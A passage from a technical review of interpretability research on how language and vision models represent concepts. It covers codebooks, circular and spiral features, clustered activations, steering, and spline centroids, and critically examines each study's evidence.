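(The paper gives both 46.7 and 46.2 percent for the retrained Wikipedia model.) The frozen networks evidently relied on information that the codes didn't carry. Most of the success in the earlier tests therefore depended on the network adapting to its codebooks, so it is weak evidence that ordinary networks work with discrete codes.

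The frozen results don't rule out regions either. Small errors in every head can build up over 24 layers, and longer codebooks might have reduced them. Tamkin and colleagues also didn't tune these variants thoroughly. On the children's stories, codes trained on the task itself did worse than codes trained only to reconstruct activations, which suggests the training went badly.

### How close a codebook is to a sparse autoencoder

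A codebook that uses more than one code at a time closely resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE outputs s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and each s is its strength. A codebook outputs c₁ + c₂ + …, the same sum with every strength fixed at 1. Eight codes chosen from 10,000 can form about 2⁹¹ different sums, so the codebook is no longer a list of regions.

Tamkin and colleagues nevertheless call their codes "features-as-points" and contrast them with directions. One of their arguments is that a single direction can hold several features, whereas a code is either present or absent. Suppose x is the position along a direction and the next layer computes the scores x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7. The first score is highest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. They too worry that codes may be poorly suited to graded properties such as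 sentiment, but suggest that a network could use several codes at once or a separate code for each level.

It is also unclear how interpretable the codes are. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises the paper for relying mainly on qualitative judgements, and Tamkin and colleagues report that they could not interpret many of the codes in their larger models.

### Codes for models that are already trained

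Few researchers have quantized the activations of an ordinary language model and measured what the model loses. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) ran the most relevant experiment in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, testing how much the strengths of an SAE's features matter. They trained SAEs and transcoders (similar tools that predict a feed-forward block's output from its input) on a frozen model, SmolLM2-135M. In one version, features had varying strengths as usual, and in the other, every active feature had strength 1. Replacing the model's activations with the on/off version's reconstructions damaged its next-token predictions more than using the usual version's.

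On average, the on/off features were easier to explain. But some were active very often, one on more than half of all tokens, and these tended to have no clear meaning. No feature with a variable strength was active on more than a tenth of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active, the on/off version lost its advantage, except in a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They suspect that information carried by weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. The extra damage suggests that the model uses the strengths, as the direction view predicts. However, both versions are sums of directions, so the experiment doesn't test regions directly.

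Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, assigned each token just one of about 400 codes, based on its last-layer activation in a frozen model. For comparison, they also grouped tokens by their strongest SAE feature. They then averaged the activations in each group, removed the direction of that average from the activation, and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. For a Qwen model, the change was 0.44 with codes and 0.34 with SAE features on news topics, 0.30 and 0.06 on film reviews, and 0.30 and 0.09 on toxic comments.

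This comparison gives little evidence about whether codes describe a model better than directions do. It ignores all but one of the SAE's features for each token and tests codes by removing directions. It also uses the last layer, where the two views differ least, and doesn't measure how well the model would work if it had to run on the codes.

Earlier, in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers placed a codebook between two layers of a frozen model, so that codes from the lower layer helped to predict activations in the higher one. They then removed a code's direction from a sentence's activation and measured how far the accuracy of a separate classifier fell. The codebook caused a larger fall than a comparable SAE in 10 of 12 settings. Language models rated how well the concepts explained a prediction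 on a scale from 1 to 3, and the averages differed little, at 1.89 for the codebook and 1.80 for the SAE.

The largest fall in accuracy was on film reviews, where removing the code reduced it from 88 to 6 percent. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50 percent, so the classifier must have been getting nearly every answer backwards, which means the information was still present. One possible explanation is that the codes contain a large component common to all reviews. Suppose the sign of an activation's second entry records whether a review is positive. If the activation is (3, 1) and its code is (1, 1), removing the code's direction means subtracting (2, 2), which leaves (1, −1) and makes the review look negative. The average cosine similarity between codes in this codebook was 0.75, which is consistent with a large common component.

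Engineers also use quantization to save memory and bandwidth. *ASTRA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits a text or image across several devices. Each device processes its own tokens in full and receives the others only as codes. One code from a list of 1,024 can replace 768 numbers, which reduces the data sent by a factor of about 2,458. Accuracy stayed within 3.58 percent of the original, but only after the researchers fine-tuned the models to work with the codes. *TRACE* (Qazi, Iosifidis and Zhang, 2026) quantizes the residual stream after the attention block in every layer, again with fine-tuning. It tests only image and video models and leaves text-generating models to future work.

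*VQKV* (2026) describes a method for compressing keys and values, the vectors that attention blocks store for earlier tokens, in unmodified language models. It does not compress the vectors for the beginning of the text or the most recent tokens. After choosing the nearest code, it quantizes the remaining error with another codebook, so each compressed vector becomes a sum of codes. In the two-dimensional example, the error after choosing (2, 0) was (−0.4, 0.3). If a second codebook contained (−0.5, 0.5), the sum would be (1.5, 0.5), and the error's length would shrink from 0.5 to 0.22.

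## Curved concepts and the division of activations into clusters

Researchers have found several features that aren't directions, including some that lie on circles or spirals and others that depend on the size of part of an activation. These features rule out the view that every concept has a single direction, but a curve isn't a region, and most of these cases fit a slightly broader version of the direction view. Shafran and colleagues' clustering method is the most direct attempt to describe language models by region, and it gives each cluster a few directions of its own.

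### Days and months on circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged on circles in GPT-2 small. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. To find these circles, they grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity and looked at what each group could reconstruct by itself.

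They wanted features that don't break down into simpler ones. A circle qualifies because, however one rotates the axes, each coordinate carries information about the other. Latitude and longitude don't qualify if they vary independently, because each can have its own direction. Dog breeds also don't qualify if only one is ever present at a time.

Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day about 51 degrees further round. Moving from Monday to Wednesday means adding (−1.22, 0.97), while moving from Friday to Sunday means adding (1.52, −0.35), which points almost the opposite way. So no single steering vector can move every day forward by two. But the same rotation works for every day, and a rotation is a matrix multiplication, so the model can use one rule for the whole space. A linear probe can also pick out any one day. For example, the dot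 product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other days.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar ones about months. The intervention had three steps:

1. Take the activations at the day's token, reduce them to their five main directions of variation, and fit a linear map from these to the day's position on a circle.
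2. Run the model on a question about Monday, but overwrite the circle position with that of another day, such as Friday. Set everything else in the activation to its average over all the questions.
3. Measure how far the model's scores shift from the old answer, Wednesday, to the new one, Sunday.

In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Friday. Two numbers were therefore enough to set which day the model counted from. The intervention also usually worked better than replacing all five main directions, but that comparison is uneven because replacing those directions left the rest of the activation unchanged, and it may still have contained some information about Monday.

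They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, so the plane divides into wedges, one for each answer. These wedges are regions of a sort, but any model that picks the highest of several linear scores produces them, as in the example with "cat", "dog" and "fish".

GPT-2 small answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a plane. They propose that an activation is still a sum of features, but that each feature may have several dimensions instead of one direction per concept, with the features in subspaces nearly at right angles to one another.

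### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. The activation for a number a was close to a fixed matrix times a list of nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value gives a line and the others give circles, and together they form a helix. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit. On that circle, 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180 degrees. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is the same as 72 degrees, the position of 2. This matches the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

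In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two spirals to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a spiral for the sum, and later blocks turn that spiral into scores for the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the spiral by giving it a problem with the wrong first number and then patching in the fitted spiral for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Patching in the real activation raised it by 8.34, the activation's nine main directions of variation by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. A spiral fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

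The spiral did worse than the main directions of variation on three other tasks: integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. On multiplication, the spiral scored 5.16 and the main directions scored 6.65. The models therefore probably represent something about numbers that the spiral leaves out.

Whether this is a counterexample depends on the choice of feature, as it did for OthelloGPT. The number itself has no single direction, but each of the nine values has one, because the activation is a matrix times those values. The "circle" with T = 2 is a line, with even numbers at one end and odd numbers at the other. Lee and colleagues list a similar spiral for the elements of the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

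### Order stored as size

A stranger representation appears in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector after each. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorise up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. A separate direction for each of the 30 possible tokens in each position would take 270 directions, but the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions. They used one direction for each token and stored the token's position by making the vector in that direction longer or shorter.

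Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), and a token has size 1 in first position and 0.1 in second. The sequence AB is (1, 0.1) and BA is (0.1, 1). To read AB, the network outputs the token with the largest size, A, then removes it, which leaves (0, 0.1), and outputs B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time. Scaling changes the meaning, because a small amount of B means that B comes second and a large amount means that it comes first.

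They tested this by replacing one token in the stored sequence. The onion method adds the difference between the new token's direction and the old one's, scaled for its position. The linear method searches for a separate subspace for each position and replaces its contents.

| Dimensions of the network | Linear method | Onion method |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
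| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The onion method also worked in the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion. The failure of the linear method in the small networks matters more. That method did work on networks of the same size that didn't receive their own outputs as input, so it isn't simply too weak for small networks. (In networks with 128 and 256 dimensions, subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked in 54 and 97 percent of cases, so those networks weren't relying only on size.)

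An onion is the clearest of these departures from the direction view, but it isn't a set of regions. The stored vector is a sum, and adding the same scaled difference replaces the second token regardless of the first. The sum is hard to read because tokens in different positions share nearly the same direction. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the features add up as vectors but aren't linearly accessible.

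Csordás and colleagues didn't look for onions in transformers. Layer normalisation wouldn't rule them out, because it would remove the overall length of such a vector but keep the ratio between 1 and 0.1.

### Curves cut into pieces

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more curves in Llama-3.1-8B, including ones for age and temperature. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface that combined hue and lightness. When the researchers moved an activation from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly. This is evidence against a sharp border between neighbouring values, though borders could still exist between unrelated topics.

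They describe an activation as a sum of points, each taken from a different curve or surface. If every curve is a straight ray from the origin, this description reduces to the usual linear representation hypothesis. They use it to work out what an SAE would do with curves, but don't claim that real models follow it exactly.

An SAE can represent a circle with a different direction for each stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. It can also use the same few directions for every point, since a circle lies in a plane. Real SAEs mixed the two methods, with many overlapping directions active at once. In a test with artificial curves, an SAE was best at reusing a small group of directions when about four were active at a time.

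A direction that is active only near Thursday works much like a label for one part of the space. Tiling is one reason individual SAE directions can be hard to interpret or poor for steering. Steering by adding one of these directions may push an activation off the curve instead of along it.

### Clusters with their own directions

Shafran and colleagues cut up the space on purpose. Their model of overlapping clouds, described at the start, is a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical method from the 1990s. In this model, an activation x in cluster k is

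x = mean_k + W_k z + noise

Here mean_k is the cluster mean, and W_k is a matrix whose columns are the cluster's ten directions. The numbers in z are the activation's coordinates along these directions, and they follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The noise is independent for each entry of the activation.

They made 12 of these models, using two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters. They first found rough clusters in a sample of 4 million activations, then adjusted all the means, directions and noise levels together to make the full set of activations as probable as possible.

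The method assigns an activation to clusters by comparing how well each one explains it:

R_k = p_k × f_k(x) / (sum of p_j × f_j(x) over all clusters j)

The number p_k is the overall share of activations in cluster k, and f_k(x) is the density of that cluster's cloud at x. An activation can belong partly to several clusters, and its values of R add up to 1.

Suppose the activation (3.6, 0.8) could belong to either of two equally common clusters. Cluster A has its mean at (4, 0) and varies along (−1, 2). Cluster B has its mean at (3, 1) and varies along (0, 1). If the noise has a variance of 0.1 in each entry, R is about 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. The activation is closer to B's mean, but A fits it better because A varies in the direction that leads from its mean to the activation.

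With soft assignment, the clusters have no definite borders unless one assigns each activation to the cluster with the largest R. This matters less when one cluster takes nearly all of the weight, which can easily happen because small differences in fit add up over thousands of dimensions. Shafran and colleagues describe their method as reconstructing each activation from one cluster.

### One activation described three ways

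The same activation, (3.6, 0.8), shows what clusters add to a codebook, and what they share with directions.

| Description | What it records | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster mean alone | Cluster A | (4, 0) | 0.89 |
| Cluster mean and local direction | Cluster A, and 0.4 along (−1, 2) | (3.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Two global directions | 3.6 along (1, 0) and 0.8 along (0, 1) | (3.6, 0.8) | 0 |

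The mean alone works like a codebook that represents each activation with a single code. Adding a local direction removes the reconstruction error, but so does using two directions that are the same everywhere. We therefore can't tell from an accurate reconstruction whether the activation consists of a region and an offset or of two features.

The cluster description needs only one number for this activation, while the global description needs two, but the cluster description must also store a mean and a direction for every cluster. With 8,000 clusters and ten directions in each, that makes about 88,000 vectors. Shafran and colleagues write each reconstruction as a weighted sum of vectors from this list, as an SAE does. The main difference is that their method restricts which vectors can occur together, because it uses a cluster's directions only when the activation belongs to that cluster.

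On real activations, the local directions reduced the error, but much of it remained. Without them, the mean squared error was 1.3 to 1.5 times as high. In the earlier of the two Gemma layers, 1,000 clusters with ten local directions each had an error of 1.098, about the same as the 1.104 for 32,000 clusters described by their means alone.

The paper's text states that SAEs always had lower error than the cluster model, but this doesn't match its figures. With 32,000 clusters, the cluster model had the lower error in two of the four layers, by a wide margin in the earlier Llama layer (0.004 against 0.023).

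### What the clusters contain

Some clusters were narrow and others broad. One narrow cluster in Llama contained uses of the word "National", and its local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. A broad one covered film and fiction, with local directions for fantasy, television and spy stories.

Gemma's clusters were mostly about particular tokens, especially when there were many clusters, while Llama's stayed mostly about topics even with 32,000 clusters. The two models differ in several ways, including how they normalise activations, and nobody has shown which difference explains this. If regions were the natural units of language models in general, we might expect the two models' clusters to be more alike, though researchers chose the number of clusters in both cases.

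A single concept also often covers several clusters. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate clusters within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. For 670 clusters, Shafran and colleagues asked a language model which of the three nearest clusters shared the same theme. At least one did in 61 percent of cases, and all three did in 20 percent. Finding a whole concept can therefore require grouping clusters, just as it can require collecting the SAE directions that tile a circle.

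They also compared how much of each reconstruction people could interpret. Across 50 activations per method, interpretable parts made up an average of 96 percent of a cluster reconstruction and 29 percent of an SAE reconstruction, measured by vector length. But the two methods had different tests for interpretability. A local offset counted as interpretable if the activation had something in common with its neighbours in the cluster, while an SAE direction counted if an existing description of it matched the text.

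### Finding where a model stores a fact

Shafran and colleagues then tested whether the clusters help to locate information that the model uses. They tried to find the part of an activation that carries one variable, such as a place's continent, and to change the model's answer by changing only that part. The four variables were continent, country, language, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

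They compared the clusters with principal components (PCA), SAEs and two supervised methods. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns from labelled examples which components to change. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a suitable rotation of the whole space.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Clusters | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
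| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The clusters beat DBM, a strong baseline, on five of the eight tasks. Shafran and colleagues used the same labelled masking step to choose among the clusters' components, so the clusters weren't fully unsupervised here. They also fitted new, much smaller models with 25 to 250 clusters to the benchmark's own training data, and reported the best settings.

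More seriously, the five wins don't seem to depend on having clusters. All five are on continent, country or language, where a single factor analyzer, with one mean and one set of directions for the whole space, scored the same as the mixture. On Gemma, the cluster means alone also did about as well as the full method. Either description was good enough, so these results aren't evidence for one over the other.

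The mixture beat the single factor analyzer by a wide margin on the multiple-choice task, but possibly only because the single factor analyzer had too few directions. It scored about 35 percent on both models, compared with 80.2 and 70.5 for the mixture. It had only as many directions as one cluster has, while the mixture had that many in each of at least 100 clusters. PCA, which like the single factor analyzer uses the same directions everywhere, scored 77.9 on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama.

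DAS, which looks for one linear subspace that works for every input, did better than the clusters on six of the eight tasks. This shows that these variables have good global linear descriptions. DAS had more help from labels, though, so the result doesn't show that clusters are a bad description.

### Steering towards a cluster mean

There are two ways to steer with a cluster. One moves the activation part of the way to the cluster mean, and the other adds an offset along the cluster's directions:

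new x = (1 − a)x + a × mean_k

new x = x + W_k v

The strength a lies between 0 and 1, and v sets how far to move along each direction. With a = 0.5 and a mean of (4, 0), the activation (0, 2) moves to (2, 1), a shift of (2, −1), while (6, 6) moves to (5, 3), a shift of (−1, −3). Unlike in ordinary steering, the shift depends on the starting point.

This looks like a method only the region view would suggest, but it is close to adding a vector. The formula for moving to the mean is the same as

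(1 − a) × (x + a/(1 − a) × mean_k)

At a = 0.5, this adds the mean to the activation and halves the result. The next block normalises its input, so the halving has essentially no effect on what that block computes. The halving matters later because it makes each following block's output larger relative to the original activation.

In a test on Gemma, Shafran and colleagues found that moving an activation towards a cluster's mean scored 0.24 on average, while adding the mean to the activation scored 0.124. They conclude that a cluster mean represents an absolute position. The gap might also arise because moving towards the mean shrinks the original activation, or because of the strengths they chose.

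For the main test, they steered the prompt "I think that" towards 250 random clusters in each layer, using 15 strengths and eight completions for each. A language model gave every completion two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well it matched the concept and one for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two at the best strength for each cluster. They did the same for SAE directions and difference-of-means vectors.

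On Gemma, the median score with clusters was roughly double that of the other two methods. On Llama it was about a third higher, except at the earlier layer. Using more clusters didn't consistently help. Telling the model in the prompt what to write about worked better than any of the unsupervised methods, and so did ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns a direction.

The gain over SAEs is large, but the methods had different targets. The target for each cluster was a description of its own typical texts, while the target for each SAE direction was an existing description of that direction. Broad topics may be easier to produce and recognise than the narrower features that SAEs often find. The difference-of-means vectors also had the SAE descriptions as targets, so comparing clusters with them has the same problem. Clusters also produced less fluent text in most settings. Although the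 score doubled, 0.24 is still far below the maximum of 2.

### Clusters of images and text

In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (August 2026) extended the method to two models that take both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They fitted 8,192 clusters to each of three layers per model and counted how many contained a substantial share of both kinds of input. From the earliest layer to the latest, the number rose from 0 to 55 to 472 in LLaVA. In Qwen, it fell from 464 to 61 and then rose to 128. Qwen feeds image information into several early layers, which may explain the high count in the earliest of the three.

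Steering towards cluster means again did well in early and middle layers. When Kachko and colleagues moved the image activations in an early LLaVA layer towards clusters made up mostly of images, the median score was 1.307 out of 2, compared with 0.227 for an SAE and 0.094 for difference-of-means vectors. People who rated 80 outputs gave median scores of 1.64 for cluster steering, 1.43 for prompting and about 0.3 for the other two methods.

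The difference-of-means baseline was probably weak. The researchers built its vectors only from sentences, using the same templates for every concept, but added them to image activations. No cluster in that LLaVA layer mixed images with text, so the vectors came from a different part of the space than the image activations. They might have failed because they were used outside their own region. But moving image activations towards clusters of text worked almost as well (1.244) as moving them towards clusters of images, so distance from the text activations can't be the whole explanation.

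In the last layers Kachko and colleagues tested, steering towards clusters became unreliable, and difference-of-means vectors often did better when the target was a text cluster. They suggest that moving towards a mean is too weak a push so close to the output.

### Whether the model uses the clusters

Clusters can fit activations well even where the model has no regions. Suppose activations spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Eight cluster means, each covering an eighth of the circle, would leave a typical error of 0.22. Giving each cluster one local direction, tangent to the circle, would reduce this to about 0.02. The fit is good, but the activations are spread as evenly across the cluster boundaries as within the clusters. Two global directions would reproduce the whole circle exactly.

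The days of the week are a real example of this problem. In most text their activations form seven clumps, so seven clusters would fit well. But when Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Wednesday", the activations moved from Wednesday towards Tuesday, so the space between the clumps had meaning too.

Steering shows that the position of a cluster mean affects the output, which a good fit alone can't show. But steering doesn't show that the model processes activations differently on the two sides of a border between clusters. To show this, researchers would need to find either a jump in the output at the border or a direction whose effect changes there.

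Shafran and colleagues report some evidence on the last point that favours directions. Adding a cluster's local direction often had the expected effect even when the activation wasn't in that cluster. For example, one direction from a cluster about superheroes promoted "Joker" and "Gotham", and another promoted "Superman" and "Clark". They offer these examples only as qualitative evidence, and didn't measure whether the effects were stronger inside the cluster. If the directions work equally well outside their clusters, then clusters are useful for finding directions, but a direction's meaning doesn't depend on the region.

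## The linear centroids hypothesis

Clusters describe where activations tend to lie, but even if they fit well, the model may not process activations in different clusters differently. Walker and colleagues, who published the linear centroids hypothesis in April 2026, start instead from the affine map that the network applies to each activation, which is the region view's unit of description. They summarise each map and then look for directions among the summaries. An earlier version of the idea, from 2025, was called "centroid affinity" because the summaries were expected to lie on affine sets such as lines and planes.

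### Replacing activations with slopes

The method works on any differentiable part of a network, from a single feed-forward block to the whole model:

1. Choose the part, run an input through it, and take the Jacobian there. It has one row for each output and one column for each input number.
2. Add up the rows. The result is the spline centroid, a vector as long as the part's input.
3. Repeat for many inputs, and give the vectors to an ordinary tool, such as a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or principal component analysis.

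For a single ReLU layer, the spline centroid is the spline code multiplied by the layer's weight matrix, so the method is close to Sharkey's earlier suggestion to look for directions among the spline codes. All inputs in a linear region share one centroid, so the method ignores where in the region an input lies.

A small example shows why a feature might form a line. Suppose three neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − 1), ReLU(x₁ − 2) and ReLU(x₁ − 3). As x₁ rises from 0 to 4, the centroid moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The three boundaries are parallel, so each crossing moves the centroid in the same direction. Walker and colleagues define a feature of a layer as a group of regions with nearly parallel boundaries, and prove that the centroids of neighbouring regions in such a group lie close to a line. If the directions at right angles to the boundaries all have a cosine similarity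 of at least 0.98, each step deviates from the line by at most about 20 percent of its length.

The guarantee is weaker with several layers, because the proof then gives a separate approximate line (or plane) for each linear region of the earlier layers, and there can be a great many regions. In the small network solved by hand, the boundary of the extra neuron h₃ = ReLU(y + 1) bends where it crosses the boundary of h₁. If h₃ is the output, switching it on moves the centroid by (−2, 2) in region 01 and by (−1, 3) in region 11, two directions 27 degrees apart. So in deep parts of a network, a feature's direction can still depend on the region, even among centroids. A single feed-forward block avoids this problem because it has only one nonlinear step.

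The same line of research also studies a stricter property, centroid alignment. *GrokAlign* (2025), a paper on grokking (the sudden improvement some networks show long after they have fitted their training data), calls a network centroid-aligned at an input x if its centroid there is c × x for some number c. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) found that a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition becomes centroid-aligned. Alignment differs from the linear centroids hypothesis and would make the hypothesis less distinctive. If every centroid is a rescaled copy of the input, looking for directions among centroids is much like looking for them among the activations that enter the same part of the network.

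### Readable features and used features

Walker and colleagues count something as a feature only if the network extracts it from the input and uses it to produce the output. They use a lemma to argue that activations are a poor guide to such features. According to the lemma, if a network uses the difference between two groups of inputs, a flat boundary must separate the groups' activations, but a flat boundary can also separate groups whose difference the network doesn't use.

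The claim that it isn't sufficient is sound. Suppose pictures of cats produce the activation (5, 1), pictures of dogs produce (5, −1), and the next layer multiplies the second entry by zero. A probe would separate cats from dogs perfectly, which wrongly suggests that the later layers use the difference. The spline centroid of those layers is the same for both groups, which correctly indicates that the difference has no effect on them.

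The necessity claim is doubtful, because the proof assumes that some single neuron fires for one group and not for the other. Such a neuron is already a linear probe, since it compares a dot product with a threshold, so the conclusion follows almost at once. But a network can use several neurons together to tell the groups apart. Suppose group A has the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), group B has (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5) and adds the results.

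| Group | Activation | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Spline centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| A | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−1, 1) |

The sum distinguishes the groups perfectly, so the network uses the distinction between them, but no straight line separates the activations. Neither neuron fires for all of group B. Colour in OthelloGPT has the same structure if the model stores "mine or yours" and whose turn it is along separate directions. A linear probe on the centroids also fails, because they lie on a line with group A in the middle and group B on both sides, so no single threshold separates the groups.

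A defender could correctly reply that the groups become separable one layer later, where the two neurons' outputs are (0, 0) for A and (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5) for B. This suggests a weaker lemma, that a feature the network uses must become linearly separable somewhere before the output.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give a different argument for necessity, which they call the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem. Transformers pass information through linear steps, such as the matrices an attention head uses to copy content between positions and the unembedding that scores words. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature a model decodes through one of these steps must occupy the same linear subspace in every context. The theorem doesn't rule out the example above, where the model decodes the feature with a pair of ReLUs, as a feed-forward block could. Garg and colleagues' results also leave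 room for exceptions, since a nonlinear decoder can recover features from far fewer dimensions than linear probes need.

### Polygons and coloured clothes

In the simplest experiment, Walker and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two inputs and one output to tell points inside a star-shaped polygon from points outside it. They computed centroids across the whole network. Before training, the centroids were arranged much like the input points. During training they gradually moved into lines, which were visible before the centroids reached their final positions. The network's boundaries ended up roughly parallel to the edges of the star. Neurons in the third hidden layer traced the entire outline, while neurons in the second picked out three sectors outside it. The researchers saw similar patterns with a bow tie, with a Reuleaux polygon (which has curved sides), and in networks with GELU.

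These lines are partly a consequence of the task. With a single output, the spline centroid is the gradient of that output. Near a straight edge, the output should change as a point crosses the edge and stay about the same as it moves along the edge, so the gradients there should all point at right angles to the edge. Almost any network that learned the task well would show this, so the experiment illustrates the idea well but is a weak test of it.

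The test with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, is better because the researchers controlled which information was useful. They coloured the pictures in ten colours, varied how strongly colour correlated with the type of clothing, and repeated the training with five random seeds. When colour was spurious, meaning that it didn't help predict the type of clothing, it still had a linear structure in the activations, but the centroids suppressed it.

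This supports the correct half of the lemma. It doesn't show that centroids are the best way to find unused features, because centroids include information about later computation that activations lack. It would be fairer to compare centroids with an intervention, such as removing the colour direction from the activations and checking whether the predicted clothing changes. This would also reveal an unused feature, and Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction this way.

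Walker and colleagues also looked for borders between concepts in a small network trained on handwritten digits. They moved gradually from one image to another and measured the effective dimension of the nearby centroids, roughly the number of directions along which they vary. It fell on the way between two classes, and fell further between a 3 and a 6 than between a 4 and a 9, which look more alike. The effective dimension of the activations showed no such change. The region view predicts this kind of border, and clustering can't establish it, but the result comes from two pairs of digits in one small network.

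### Sparse autoencoders on DINO

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are vision transformers, models that process an image as a sequence of patches. For each model, Walker and colleagues trained one SAE on the activations of the last feed-forward block and another on its spline centroids. They then matched each direction in the DINOv2 list to the most similar direction in the DINOv3 list. The best matches had high cosine similarities when the SAEs were trained on centroids, but a large share had similarities of only about 0.4 when they were trained on activations.

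They concluded that the unmatched directions were artefacts. This conclusion relies on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on the same features as they grow more capable. If the newer model has learned different features, a direction without a match could still be real. Comparing directions across models also requires the entries of their vectors to correspond, which they generally don't in models trained separately. Cosine similarity can also be high without shared features. Two unrelated long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 because all the numbers are positive. Shuffling the entries of one model's vectors would show how much of the match depends on such effects.

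The other comparisons used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. A linear classifier given the list of active SAE directions was more accurate on new images when the SAE was trained on centroids rather than activations. More of the centroid SAE's directions were also active on those images. In one example, the centroid SAE matched a picture of a white golf ball with black text to eight similar pictures, while the activation SAE's matches included orange balls.

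The classifier result is the most useful of these because it measures performance on images that weren't used to train the SAEs. But ten classes cover little of what DINOv2 represents. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 32,000 directions to study the same model's activations, with the linear representation hypothesis as a working baseline. A comparison at that scale would show whether centroids still do better when there are far more concepts to tell apart.

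### Evidence from language models

The test on GPT2-Large concerned one neuron, number 892 in the feed-forward block of layer 31. Clement and Joseph had found in 2023 that it helps the model predict the word "an". Walker and colleagues used a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree, which then moves to an apple tree and stops just before "an apple". They scored each neuron i by how much the centroid μ moved when they altered that neuron:

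score = average of ‖μ − μ with neuron i altered‖ / ‖μ‖

They averaged over 256 points in a small neighbourhood of the block's input at the last token. Neuron 892 scored in the top 0.2 percent, or about the top ten of the block's 5,120 neurons. The scores were stable across new draws of points and different neighbourhood sizes.

The experiment ranked one neuron, whose role was already known, on one prompt. Walker and colleagues present this as recovering circuits, but a circuit is a group of parts that work together. The score measures how much a neuron changes the block's summed slopes and doesn't involve the word "an", so a researcher who didn't know the answer would still have to find out what the ten or so top-ranked neurons do. Walker and colleagues' more modest suggestion, to use the score to filter out irrelevant neurons before slower tests, is reasonable.

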